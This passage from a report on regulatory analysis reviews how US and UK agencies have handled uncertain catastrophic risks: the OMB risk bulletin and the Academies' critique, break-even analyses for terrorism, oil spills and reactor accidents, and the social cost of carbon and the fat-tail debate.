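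When models disagreed, OMB suggested using a weighted average, which it expected experts' "judgmental probabilities" to help produce. This was close to what the 1994 committee had warned against, although OMB cited that committee's report to support its standards.

*OMB and Risk Assessment* (Copeland 2008), a history written for Congress, describes a divided response to the bulletin. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed it but thought it a significant weakness that nobody could enforce it in court. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Center for Progressive Reform wanted OMB to withdraw it. Among agencies, a Defense Department representative thought better assessments would justify the extra cost, while the head of the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre feared delays in warning doctors and patients. By his count, 92 of the 109 safety alerts the agency issued in 2005 would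 have qualified as risk assessments.

### The Academies' review of the bulletin

OMB and seven agencies had asked the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, to review the draft. The committee at first assumed it would suggest changes, but in January 2007 it unanimously called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and advised OMB to withdraw it.

One problem was that OMB defined risk assessment so broadly that the definition included documents to which some of the standards could not apply. Yet most of OMB's examples concerned toxic chemicals, and OMB neglected the engineering methods that agencies use for reactors, spacecraft and dams. OMB had also not established which agencies did poor work or what the new standards would cost. The National Research Council called the lack of a benefit-cost analysis perhaps the "most glaring omission".

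The committee also objected to OMB treating "central" and "expected" estimates as the same thing. For the dam, an agency could call either the median loss of zero or the mean loss of $100 million "central". An average could also mislead officials whose main concern was protecting children or other vulnerable people.

The requirement for a distribution "where feasible" was too vague. The committee asked whether agencies might set a higher standard of feasibility for studies whose results they disliked. It accepted that analysts could often produce a distribution, but doubted that the numbers would always be accurate. Without clear instructions, agencies might publish ranges of meaningless estimates and make their assessments worse.

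To judge what OMB could reasonably require, the committee sorted methods by how settled they were. It found that scientists agreed almost unanimously on Monte Carlo simulation and on using subjective probability to represent uncertainty. Methods for obtaining experts' judgments had passed peer review but had no agreed standard. Methods for handling conflicting models also lacked one, and the committee thought it unwise to mandate methods in either area. By 2007, an agency had little scientific ground for rejecting a probability merely because it was subjective, but could reasonably question the method used to obtain it.

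The committee's account of earlier practice shows that this is much harder for rare disasters. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of large radioactive releases from a reactor. It concluded that nobody would ever know their exact probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of such releases by tracing sequences of smaller failures. Four years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared the study's overall risk figures unreliable but praised its methods, which became the basis for later work.

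NASA officials considered numerical safety goals in 1969 but did not adopt them, saying that managers would treat the numbers as absolute. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, it emerged that early estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure had been high enough to threaten the space programme politically. NASA later made probabilistic analysis mandatory and required analysts to report its uncertainties.

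### The 2007 memorandum

OMB put the bulletin on hold, but the idea of government-wide standards resurfaced. Kim (2007), in *Senate Watching Carefully as Risk Guidelines Reemerge*, reported in May that two senators had urged OMB to abandon such standards after the White House hinted that it might revive them.

On September 19, 2007, OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy instead issued a memorandum, *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays 2007). It restated principles that the government had adopted in 1995 and added references to newer guidance. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA, told the Insurance Journal (2007) that the two offices were following the Academies' recommendations.

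Under the memorandum, agencies should still give a range of plausible estimates when they quantify a risk. It encourages quantitative uncertainty analysis where an agency can do more than a superficial job, but does not require a probability distribution. It also leaves room for each agency to write detailed technical guidance suited to its own work, as the Academies had wanted. Copeland observed that the memorandum's effect would depend on how aggressively OMB applied it, since principles such as using the best available science could be harmless or could be used to stop a rule.

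In their footnotes, Dudley and Hays quote another Academies report from 2007, on environmental models. That committee wanted policy makers to receive "more than a single probability distribution" because a single one doesn't show which uncertainties most affect the result. It also worried that if complete probabilistic analyses were routinely required, analysts would treat many uncertainties superficially. It suggested a sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that matter most, then assigning probabilities to those. The memorandum nevertheless refers agencies back to Circular A-4 for regulatory analysis, so the billion-dollar requirement stayed in force.

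### Starting from the decision

*Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that EPA plan a risk assessment around the choice the agency had to make. EPA would define the problem and its possible responses, then assess the risks, then choose a response. For the dam, officials would list inspections, repairs and a lower water level before commissioning a study, because each option raises different questions. The committee also wanted EPA to set specific criteria for departing from its default assumptions, because arguments over whether the data justified a departure had caused long delays.

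EPA then asked for advice on using uncertainty estimates in decisions. *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine, the Academies' health branch, praised EPA's technical work but found that the agency often analysed uncertainty about health without explaining whether that uncertainty affected the decision. EPA paid much less attention to uncertainty about costs and technology, which could matter more.

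The committee recommended quantitative uncertainty analysis only where it could affect the decision, much as EPA already advised managers of Superfund sites. One test is whether perfect information would change what the agency does.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The 2013 committee matched its methods to the kind of uncertainty an agency faces. In a cost-benefit analysis, they are as follows:

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Recommended method |
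|---|---|---|
| Variability and heterogeneity | The river's highest level differs from year to year | Statistical analysis of the records |
| Model and parameter uncertainty | Engineers do not know how strong the foundations are, but research could tell them | Expert judgment, including formal elicitation |
| Deep uncertainty | Engineers disagree about how the dam would fail, and research will not settle it in time | Scenarios and robust decision-making |

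Statistical estimates of rare events can be wrong even with plenty of data. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that a Category 4 hurricane would strike New Orleans once in 100 years, although two very powerful storms had recently hit the region. The Institute of Medicine explained that such an estimate may come from using a distribution with too thin a tail, or from relying on old records that no longer apply because conditions have changed. Analysts may be unable to tell which has happened.

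The choice of model can also greatly change an estimate. EPA fitted two statistical models to the same study of workers exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to find the dose that changes the risk of cancer by 1 percent. One model gave 1.38 nanograms per kilogram and the other 18.6, about thirteen times as much. Disagreement over the right model delayed the assessment for years.

The committee calls uncertainty deep when research is unlikely to reduce it before the agency must decide. This usually happens because nobody understands the underlying process or because scientists fundamentally disagree about it. The same question can therefore be deeply uncertain for an agency that must decide within a year but not for one that can wait ten years.

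The Institute of Medicine thought expert elicitation was unlikely to be productive when the key parties to a decision disagree about the model, the starting probabilities or the costs, but EPA's 2011 white paper had recommended it where credible models conflict. Elicitation can accurately record such a conflict even if it cannot resolve it. An agency that surveyed experts on AI catastrophe would probably learn how far they disagree and why, but a group that rejected the majority's model would have little reason to accept the average estimate.

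### Choosing without agreed probabilities

For deep uncertainty, the 2013 committee advised agencies to describe a range of plausible futures and look for a robust policy, meaning one that works acceptably in most of them. Such a policy may never be the best choice in any single future, but it avoids doing very badly. The committee discouraged attaching probabilities to the futures.

Suppose that the agency could also install sensors, which cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of failure by a fifth. The yearly cost of each option, including the expected losses from floods that it does not prevent, would be:

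| Option | If the chance of failure is 1 percent | If the chance of failure is 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 million | $10 million |
| Inspect | $80 million | $35 million |
| Install sensors | $85 million | $13 million |

Under each model, another option is cheaper than sensors, but by at most $5 million. Inspecting could cost $22 million more than sensors, and doing nothing could cost $15 million more. Sensors have the lowest expected cost for anyone who gives the 1 percent model between about 17 and 81 percent of the weight, so engineers who disagree sharply about the dam could still agree on sensors.

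The committee also recommended adaptive policies, which the agency can change as it learns more. For example, the agency might start by installing sensors, then order inspections if the sensors detect seepage. This works only if the warning comes early enough to act on.

These methods tend to produce cautious policies because they require a policy to perform tolerably in the worst case, and their results depend on which scenarios the analysts include. The Institute of Medicine accepted that fully containing the worst case could be wasteful and that some problems have no robust solution. It also found no operational definition of when disagreement becomes deep uncertainty, and Circular A-4 does not provide one either. The Institute suggested that agencies might use both expected values and scenarios.

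### Differences from Circular A-4

The circular requires formal analysis once a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion, even if no plausible result could change the decision. Under the 2013 committee's test, a rule as clearly worthwhile as EPA's 2004 diesel rule would need a distribution only if the distribution could affect a narrower choice, such as how strict to make the standards. A much smaller rule with net benefits close to zero might need more analysis.

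The two also differ on irreversible harm. OMB generally assumes risk neutrality, so decisions normally rest on expected value. The Institute of Medicine warned that relying on expected values "may be highly inadvisable" when an agency cannot reverse the consequences, or can do so only at great cost, and suggested giving the bad outcomes more weight. It did not say how much more, so an agency would still have to choose and defend a figure.

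The Academies continued to use probabilities for distant or disputed outcomes. Their 2017 report on the social cost of carbon, *Valuing Climate Damages*, recommended expert elicitation to help project future emissions and discussed how to carry it out in an appendix. Scenario analysis alone was unsuitable because the government wanted a dollar value for the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide, which cannot be calculated from unweighted scenarios.

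## Break-even analysis of terrorism, oil spills and nuclear accidents

An agency may know roughly what a disaster and a precaution would cost, but not how likely the disaster is or how much the precaution would help. In such cases agencies have used break-even analysis, which Circular A-4 recommends for important unquantified benefits. They calculate how high the missing number must be for the precaution's benefits to equal its costs, and officials then judge whether it is likely to be that high. The 2023 revision of the circular, since withdrawn, discussed using the method for catastrophes.

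### The break-even condition

Suppose that a disaster would cost D, and that its yearly probability is p without a rule and q with it. The rule costs C a year. Its expected benefit is (p − q) × D, so it is worth its cost if:

(p − q) × D ≥ C, or p − q ≥ C ÷ D

The dam inspections cost $30 million a year and guard against a $10 billion flood, so to break even they must lower the yearly probability of failure by at least 0.3 percentage points. If that probability is below 0.3 percent without inspections, the inspections are not worth their cost even if they prevent every failure.

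Agencies also express the threshold as a frequency or as a share of the existing risk. As a frequency, the inspections break even if they prevent one flood every 333 years on average (D ÷ C). As a share, if the expected loss without the rule is L a year, the rule must prevent at least C ÷ L of it. A percentage is easier to picture, but calculating L requires an estimate of the disaster's probability, which the agency was trying to avoid.

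### Border security after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to justify costly rules without knowing how often terrorists would strike or how many attacks each rule would stop. One such rule specified the documents that people from Western Hemisphere countries needed to enter the US by land. The rule followed from a 2004 act that required a plan for reliably checking travellers' identity and citizenship (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007, RAND Corporation working paper).

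In the published version, Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, began with a model that the company Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The model combines many attack scenarios with estimates of their damage and likelihood, and the likelihoods rest partly on experts' judgment. It gave an expected loss from terrorism of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value placed on casualties. The researchers then calculated the "critical risk reduction", the share of this loss that the rule would have to prevent. It was between 7 and 13 percent, which implies that the rule cost about $350 million a year:

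$350 million ÷ $5.2 billion ≈ 7 percent

$350 million ÷ $2.7 billion ≈ 13 percent

For a single kind of attack that would cost $100 billion, breaking even on the same $350 million requires cutting the yearly probability by 0.35 percentage points, or preventing one attack about every 286 years.

If the true risk of terrorism was half the model's estimate, the critical reduction doubled to between 14 and 26 percent. If the risk was twice the estimate, the critical reduction fell to between 3.5 and 6.6 percent. Large attacks are too rare to check which risk level is right. The study also did not estimate how much of the risk the document checks would remove. With the model's original risk estimate, an official who guessed 10 percent would have approved the rule using the higher estimate of losses and rejected it using the lower one. Even a good estimate of how many terrorists the checks would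 catch would not have been enough to determine the reduction in risk, because some of those people might have found another way in.

Other border rules raised the same problem. The department sponsored a RAND conference on how to assess their benefits (proceedings in Greenfield, Willis and LaTourrette, *Assessing the Benefits of U.S. Customs and Border Protection Regulatory Actions*).

### The offshore well-control rule

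In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. Six years later the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, issued a rule on blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well when workers lose control of it. *The Department of the Interior's Final Rule on Offshore Well Control* (Comay 2016) reports that the rule drew on findings about the causes of the spill.

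BSEE did not know how much the rule would reduce the risk of a spill. In the 2015 proposal, it estimated the benefits of reductions in that risk from 0 to 20 percent. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, pointed out that even a 20 percent cut in both spills and workers' deaths would leave a net cost of nearly $120 million over ten years, unless BSEE also counted the time companies would save.

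That saving came from a provision that relaxed an older requirement, letting companies pressure-test blowout preventers less often during some operations. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported BSEE's finding that the time saved was worth more than the whole rule cost. RFF's *The 2016 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule* puts the margin at over $500 million. BSEE could therefore show that the package's benefits exceeded its costs without knowing the risk of a spill.

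However, a later administration could split the package, keeping the relaxed testing and repealing the safety requirements, whose value depended on the unknown reduction in risk. RFF's *The Obama Administration's Offshore Drilling Safety Rule* describes an analysis of this option by Krupnick and Echarte, who found that the requirements would break even if they cut the risk of spills by 31 percent. BSEE had assumed that the rule would cut it by 1 percent, and admitted that this understated the benefits. According to Resources, RFF's magazine, BSEE could argue that repealing the requirements would bring a net benefit of $676 million over ten years, but only by ignoring the real reduction in risk. BSEE kept a number of the requirements when it revised the rule, and even the industry had not asked for full repeal.

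The units of a break-even figure can sway an official. A sum of $676 million over ten years is about $68 million a year, and BP has put its own costs from Deepwater Horizon at more than $60 billion. Preventing one spill that expensive about every 880 years would be worth $68 million a year. That sounds easier to achieve than a 31 percent cut in risk. An agency that publishes only one of these figures is influencing its readers, perhaps unintentionally.

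### Reactor accidents

Severe reactor accidents are also rare, but nuclear regulators estimate their probability instead of working backwards from the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main study of this kind, NUREG-1150 (1990), covered five American plants. It built on the step-by-step approach of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

Suppose that a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2 percent of the time, and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of an accident by this route is:

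0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 in a million

If there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a single event, such as a flood, disables both generators, the probability rises to about 7 in a million. Diagrams called fault trees organise thousands of calculations like this.

Engineers had failure records for many parts but little data on some stages of an accident, such as the pressure at which a containment building would burst. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used expert judgment to fill these gaps in a 1987 draft, then redid the work more formally after reviewers criticized it. It convened panels of experts, trained them in probability and asked each expert for a probability distribution. Analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights and used the results in a simulation. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the study put the average probability of core damage from failures inside the plant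 at about 40 in a million a year, with a 90 percent range from about 7 to 130 in a million.

An agency can use figures like these to calculate a benefit directly. If an accident would cost $100 billion, flood protection that cut its yearly probability by 5 in a million would be worth $500,000 a year.

A fault tree includes only the failures that analysts think of. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) lists tsunamis that cause meltdowns among the disasters that agencies failed to foresee, and at Fukushima in 2011 a tsunami knocked out most of the emergency generators at once. Terrorism is even harder to model with a fault tree, because attackers look for the weakest point and change their plans when defences improve. An AI catastrophe has no parts with failure records like those of pumps and generators.

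### The UK's premises-security law

In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The public inquiry recommended a legal duty on venues to protect visitors from terrorism, and Parliament created one in the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025. The Act is known as Martyn's Law, after one of the victims. Under the version the government assessed, premises holding 200 to 799 people would have to plan what to do in an attack, and larger ones would also have to assess their risks and take reasonably practicable security measures.

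The Home Office's 2024 impact assessment, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill*, estimates that the law covers 178,900 premises and will cost £1,834.5 million over ten years, with a range from £596 million to £4.9 billion. The only benefit given a monetary value is a fall in ordinary crime from extra cameras and guards, worth £20.4 million. The Home Office wrote that it could not value the reduction in harm from terrorism because it could not predict future attacks or the law's effect on them.

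It did not calculate a break-even point, but it published most of the numbers needed for one. Spread evenly over ten years at the 3.5 percent discount rate it used, the net cost is about £211 million a year. The share of losses that the law must prevent depends on which losses count:

| Measure of the loss from terrorism | Loss per year | Share the law must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from 2005 to July 2023, at £3.0 million each | £16 million | 1,300 percent |
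| Direct cost of the five attacks of 2017, if repeated every year | £196 million | 107 percent |
| RAND Europe's estimate of the wider cost from 2004 to 2016 | £3.6 billion | 6 percent |

On the first two measures, the law's costs exceed its benefits even if it prevents every attack. Both measures understate the losses, since neither includes the wider damage to the economy and the first also leaves out injuries. But they also overstate what the law could prevent, because it would have applied to only two of the five places attacked in 2017. The third measure uses a total of £43.7 billion that the Home Office quoted in an earlier version of its assessment. The RPC's *Martyn's Law* (2023) asked the department to clarify whether this figure was yearly or for the whole period, and how reliable it was. The table treats it as a total for the whole period. If it were yearly, the law would have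 to prevent only 0.5 percent of the loss to break even.

The RPC rated the earlier version not fit for purpose in March 2023 and the final one fit for purpose in August 2024. The RPC's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024) explains that the ratings depended only on the estimated cost to business and the assessment of small firms, not on the benefits. The small-firms assessment was the one that failed in 2023. Both times the committee called the cost-benefit analysis "weak" and found no evidence that the measures would reduce terrorism at small venues. It also wanted more analysis of whether attackers would move to less protected places, such as streets. The Home Office counted some displacement as a benefit because it might send attackers to less crowded places.

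The cost estimate was also unreliable. The net cost fell from £2.7 billion to £1.8 billion between the two versions because the government had exempted the smallest venues and the Home Office had found that it had misread hours as working days in survey answers about risk assessments.

The Home Office justified the law by its objectives, which the existing voluntary approach did not meet. It also expected the public to feel safer, although the RPC thought that reminding small venues about terrorism might make people more anxious. Mueller and Stewart argue in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards and not let emotion overwhelm the analysis. In February 2025 the minister promised a review of whether the law had met its objectives (Hanson 2025, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill*). Deadly attacks are so rare that a few years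 of data are unlikely to show how many lives the law has saved.

### Sunstein's case for the method and Farber's reply

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, wanted agencies to use break-even analysis more systematically. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he compares an agency to a property company that does not know how much rent its flats will bring in. If the company needs $800 a month and worse flats nearby rent for $900, it can go ahead. Likewise, an agency can approve a rule if the lower bound on its benefits is above the cost, or reject it if the upper bound is below the cost. If it has no bounds, it may find a useful comparison, such as the value of a statistical life, which was then about $9 million. Failing that, it can offer a "conditional justification", stating what information is missing and what would have to be true for the rule to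 be worth its cost.

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in the same issue of the *California Law Review*. Agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to give a single estimate, and Farber doubted that they would then know enough to set reliable bounds. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident tend to dismiss the risk, and colleagues who think alike reinforce the habit. OIRA's staff may do the same. Once an agency publishes its bounds, readers may ignore anything outside them.

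He was especially worried about rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose a rule costs $30 million and has a 90 percent chance of producing $5 million in benefits and a 10 percent chance of producing $400 million. The benefits will probably fall short of the $30 million threshold, but their expected value is $44.5 million, so the rule passes. An official who asks only whether the benefits are likely to exceed the threshold will reject it. The official should instead compare the threshold with the expected value, but calculating that value requires probabilities that the agency did not have.

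Farber preferred to consider alternatives, including expert elicitation, which would at least bring in people from outside the agency. He also thought that Sunstein went further than OMB, which recommends break-even figures as an aid to judgment, not as the deciding test. But he called his conclusions tentative and had not examined the agencies' analyses case by case. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed break-even analysis as long as it did not divert effort from measuring benefits properly.

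Sunstein later conceded in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the method falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis because important variables are missing. His position is closer to Farber's than it first appears. Conditional justification shows which judgment is missing, but someone still has to make it. Farber's objection is strongest when an agency publishes a threshold and declares that the benefits surely exceed it without giving reasons, because the decision then rests on a probability that nobody has stated or defended.

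### When the threshold decides the matter

A break-even threshold settles the decision if every credible estimate of the unknown number falls on the same side of it. Otherwise, as with the border rule, the agency learns what it most needs to find out but still can't tell whether the rule is worth its cost.

Passing a break-even test, even easily, shows only that a rule is better than no rule, whereas agencies should normally choose the option with the highest net benefits. In Farber's example, the Justice Department's standards on prison rape passed so easily that some commenters asked for stricter ones, but the department refused, for reasons he found dubious. To compare two options, an agency has to calculate a separate break-even threshold for the extra cost of the stricter one.

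The same applies to the parts of a package. The 154,600 smaller premises account for about £510 million of the British law's cost, or about £60 million a year, based on the Home Office's figures for each site. If preventing a death is valued at £3.0 million, that part of the law would have to save about 20 lives a year to break even. Terrorism of every kind killed about five people a year in Britain between 2005 and 2023. Counting injuries and wider economic losses would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot. But preventing an attack at a large arena would count towards it only if the duties on small venues had helped.

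## Climate catastrophe, the social cost of carbon and the dispute over extreme outcomes

Nobody knows the probability of a climate catastrophe either, but US officials went further than break-even analysis and in 2010 gave agencies a dollar figure for the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, called the social cost of carbon. Agencies multiplied this figure by the number of tonnes a rule would avoid. At $21 a tonne, a rule that avoided a million tonnes had a climate benefit of $21 million. Economists disputed whether any such figure could account for the worst outcomes, and in 2025 the government withdrew its figure, citing uncertainty as one reason.

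### How the working group calculated the figure

Before 2010, agencies chose their own values for the social cost of carbon. One fuel-economy rule used $2 a tonne for damage within the US and $33 for damage worldwide. The White House then convened staff from several agencies to agree on common values. The *Technical Support Document* (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2010) describes their method.

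The group gave equal weight to three existing computer models: DICE, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus; PAGE, by Chris Hope; and FUND, by Richard Tol. Each converts emissions into warming, and warming into lost consumption. The calculation had five steps:

1. Take one of five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions.
2. Draw a value for climate sensitivity, which is the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.
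3. Calculate the damage in each year up to 2300.
4. Add a little more carbon dioxide in one year and calculate the damage again.
5. Subtract the first result from the second, discount the difference back to the year of the emission, and divide by the extra tonnes.

PAGE and FUND also drew some of their other inputs at random. The group had 10,000 estimates for each of the fifteen combinations of model and scenario, which made 150,000 estimates at each of three discount rates.

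The group fitted four curves to an estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which had put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, and probably between 2 and 4.5°C. The curves were similar in the middle of the range but differed at the extremes. The 95th percentile was 7.1°C on the curve the group chose and between 5.2 and 6.0°C on the others. The group preferred its curve partly because it came from a theory of how the climate responds, whereas the others were convenient shapes. The group also ruled out any value above 10°C.

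The group considered assigning probabilities to the five scenarios but found too little information to do so rigorously. It then weighted them equally, which has the same effect as giving each a probability of 20 percent.

### The 95th-percentile figure

For emissions in 2010, the group published averages of $5, $21 and $35 a tonne, at discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 percent. It added a fourth figure of $65, the 95th percentile at the 3 percent rate, to represent damage in the upper tail of the distribution.

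The group published a high figure alongside the averages mainly to account for risk aversion. The averages assume risk neutrality, as Circular A-4 generally does, and the group did not know how risk-averse an agency should be.

A percentile is a crude substitute for a catastrophe estimate. If every result above the 95th percentile had been ten times larger, the average would have risen sharply, but the fourth figure would still have been $65. The group also did not tell agencies how much weight to give that figure.

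The omitted part of the distribution may matter a great deal. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability below 5 percent.

The three models also treated catastrophe differently. DICE included a 4 percent chance of catastrophe at 2.5°C of warming, based on a 1994 survey of experts. In PAGE, the chance was near zero at that temperature and rose with further warming. FUND left catastrophes out. PAGE's 95th-percentile estimate of the social cost of carbon averaged $113 a tonne across the scenarios, compared with $58 for DICE.

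### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman raised a more basic objection in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that the expected loss from an open-ended catastrophe may have no finite value, and called this the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from the value of money to people who have lost most of their consumption. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth (1 ÷ c)^η times as much as it is today, where c is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone left with a tenth. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a dollar rises without limit.

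The next step concerns how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, it falls at least exponentially. In a fat-tailed one it falls more slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century that both give about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C:

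| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5 percent | 10.3 percent |
| 10°C | 0.67 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 20°C | 0.0045 percent | 1.7 percent |

Weitzman then explained why the tail should be fat. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, scientists must estimate its width from a limited number of studies, and the true width may be greater than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. More studies make the tail less important, but it remains fat after any finite number of them.

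Finally, the argument multiplies the probability of each disaster by the value of a dollar in it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1 percent chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01 percent chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With η at 2, the products are:

0.01 × 100 = 1

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before but adds ten times as much to the total, so the sum is infinite. If each were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the additions would shrink and the sum would be finite.

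Taken literally, an infinite result means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming slightly. Weitzman did not recommend this. He concluded that an analyst who leaves out the far tail must justify doing so, because that tail could outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate.

For climate change, he combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity with a rough allowance for further warming from sources such as methane in thawing soils. He estimated about a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and about a 1 percent chance that it would cause more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and in his theory that uncertainty is a reason to worry more.

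### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics but thought the assumptions too strong. The expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough, and people are risk-averse enough, that the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls as losses grow.

To see whether real economies meet this condition, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the ten-year periods. But the frequency of declines dropped fast enough as their size increased that, on a typical estimate, η would have to be at least 4 for the sum to be infinite. Weitzman treated 2 as a plausible value.

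This evidence is weaker than it looks because none of the declines was a global catastrophe, and those countries could still trade with, borrow from or send refugees to a functioning world. Nordhaus acknowledged that climate shocks differ from other shocks but thought both raised similar questions about how societies cope.

He also objected to the assumption that a dollar can become infinitely valuable, which implies that the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

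Another of his objections bears directly on cost-benefit analysis. The theorem concerns the size of the danger and does not model any policy, but the benefit of a rule depends on how much it changes the tail. If no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, for example, those strikes would add nothing to the benefits of any policy, however terrible they were.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the evidence on warming. Weitzman had averaged the upper 5 percent levels of the 22 studies. Nordhaus had argued in an earlier draft that if the studies contain independent information, combining them properly would give a narrower range. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models, not as repeated measurements of the same thing. He added that a 2 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 6.4°C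 would disturb him too.

Weitzman and Nordhaus both saw that the problem extended beyond climate. Weitzman listed pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems" among possible disasters of similar scale, though he thought climate change more worrying. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

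### The effect of a cap

A cap on either the warming or the loss makes the expected value finite. Nordhaus proposed an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity, based on 400,000 years of ice-core records. Pindyck preferred to limit the value of a dollar, arguing that even death or the end of civilisation has a very large but finite value.

Weitzman had already used such a cap and found that the answer depends on where the analyst sets it. His cap reflects how much consumption society would give up for a small reduction in the risk of its own destruction. If he values survival at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If he values it at 100 times, roughly the usual value of one statistical life, the figure falls to 33 percent.

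A cap can even reverse the ranking of fat and thin tails. In Pindyck's simple model, warming of 10°C destroys 91 percent of consumption. The table shows how many times more an extra dollar is worth, on average, than it would be without warming, if η is 2 and its value stops rising at a chosen temperature:

| Value of a dollar stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
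| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed distribution makes the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it gives more weight to moderate warming. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is right, and no data can settle the value of a civilisation. An expected value for an unprecedented catastrophe is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the cap and how much the result changes when the cap changes.

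The working group knew of the dispute in 2010 and decided that economists needed to do more research before agencies could account for such risks in regulatory analysis.

### Criticism of the damage functions and EPA's 2023 update

A similar objection applied to the models' damage functions, which convert warming into lost consumption. Nordhaus had fitted the DICE function to estimates of the damage at 2.5°C of warming and assumed that damage rises with the square of the warming. At 10°C of warming, the function gives a loss of 19 percent. Weitzman pointed out that many formulas fit the estimates for mild warming equally well but give very different losses at high temperatures. In his view, economists used the standard formula because it was familiar and easy to interpret.

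Pindyck extended the criticism in 2013. He argued that modellers had chosen their damage functions and other key inputs more or less arbitrarily, so the models gave a false impression of precision. The working group had conceded much of this in 2010. It called the functions incomplete and highly uncertain, but said it could not find a better way to estimate damages without starting its own research programme. Its practical defence was that agencies had to decide about emissions anyway, and would otherwise leave climate damage out of a rule's total benefits.

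In 2013 the group updated its figures using newer versions of the same three models, and it later reissued them with minor corrections (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2015). EPA made larger changes in 2023. It adopted new damage estimates, some based on statistical studies of how heat affects deaths, farming and energy use. It based its projections of growth and emissions partly on expert judgment, as the National Academies had recommended in 2017. It also built risk aversion into its averages, which removed the main reason for a separate 95th-percentile figure. A lower discount rate helped raise its central estimate to $190 a tonne. The new studies answered part of Pindyck's objection, but nobody can observe how a modern economy copes with 10°C of warming.

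### Withdrawal in 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. Nine days later the Transportation Department barred its staff from using the social cost of carbon and told them to follow the 2003 Circular A-4, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* (2025).

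OIRA followed on May 5 with guidance for all agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. In it, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and expected the cases that call for a dollar value to be "few to none". Clark said that even agencies that must estimate a rule's effect on emissions should not put a dollar value on it, because the uncertainties "are too great". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the memorandum revoked EPA's $190 figure.

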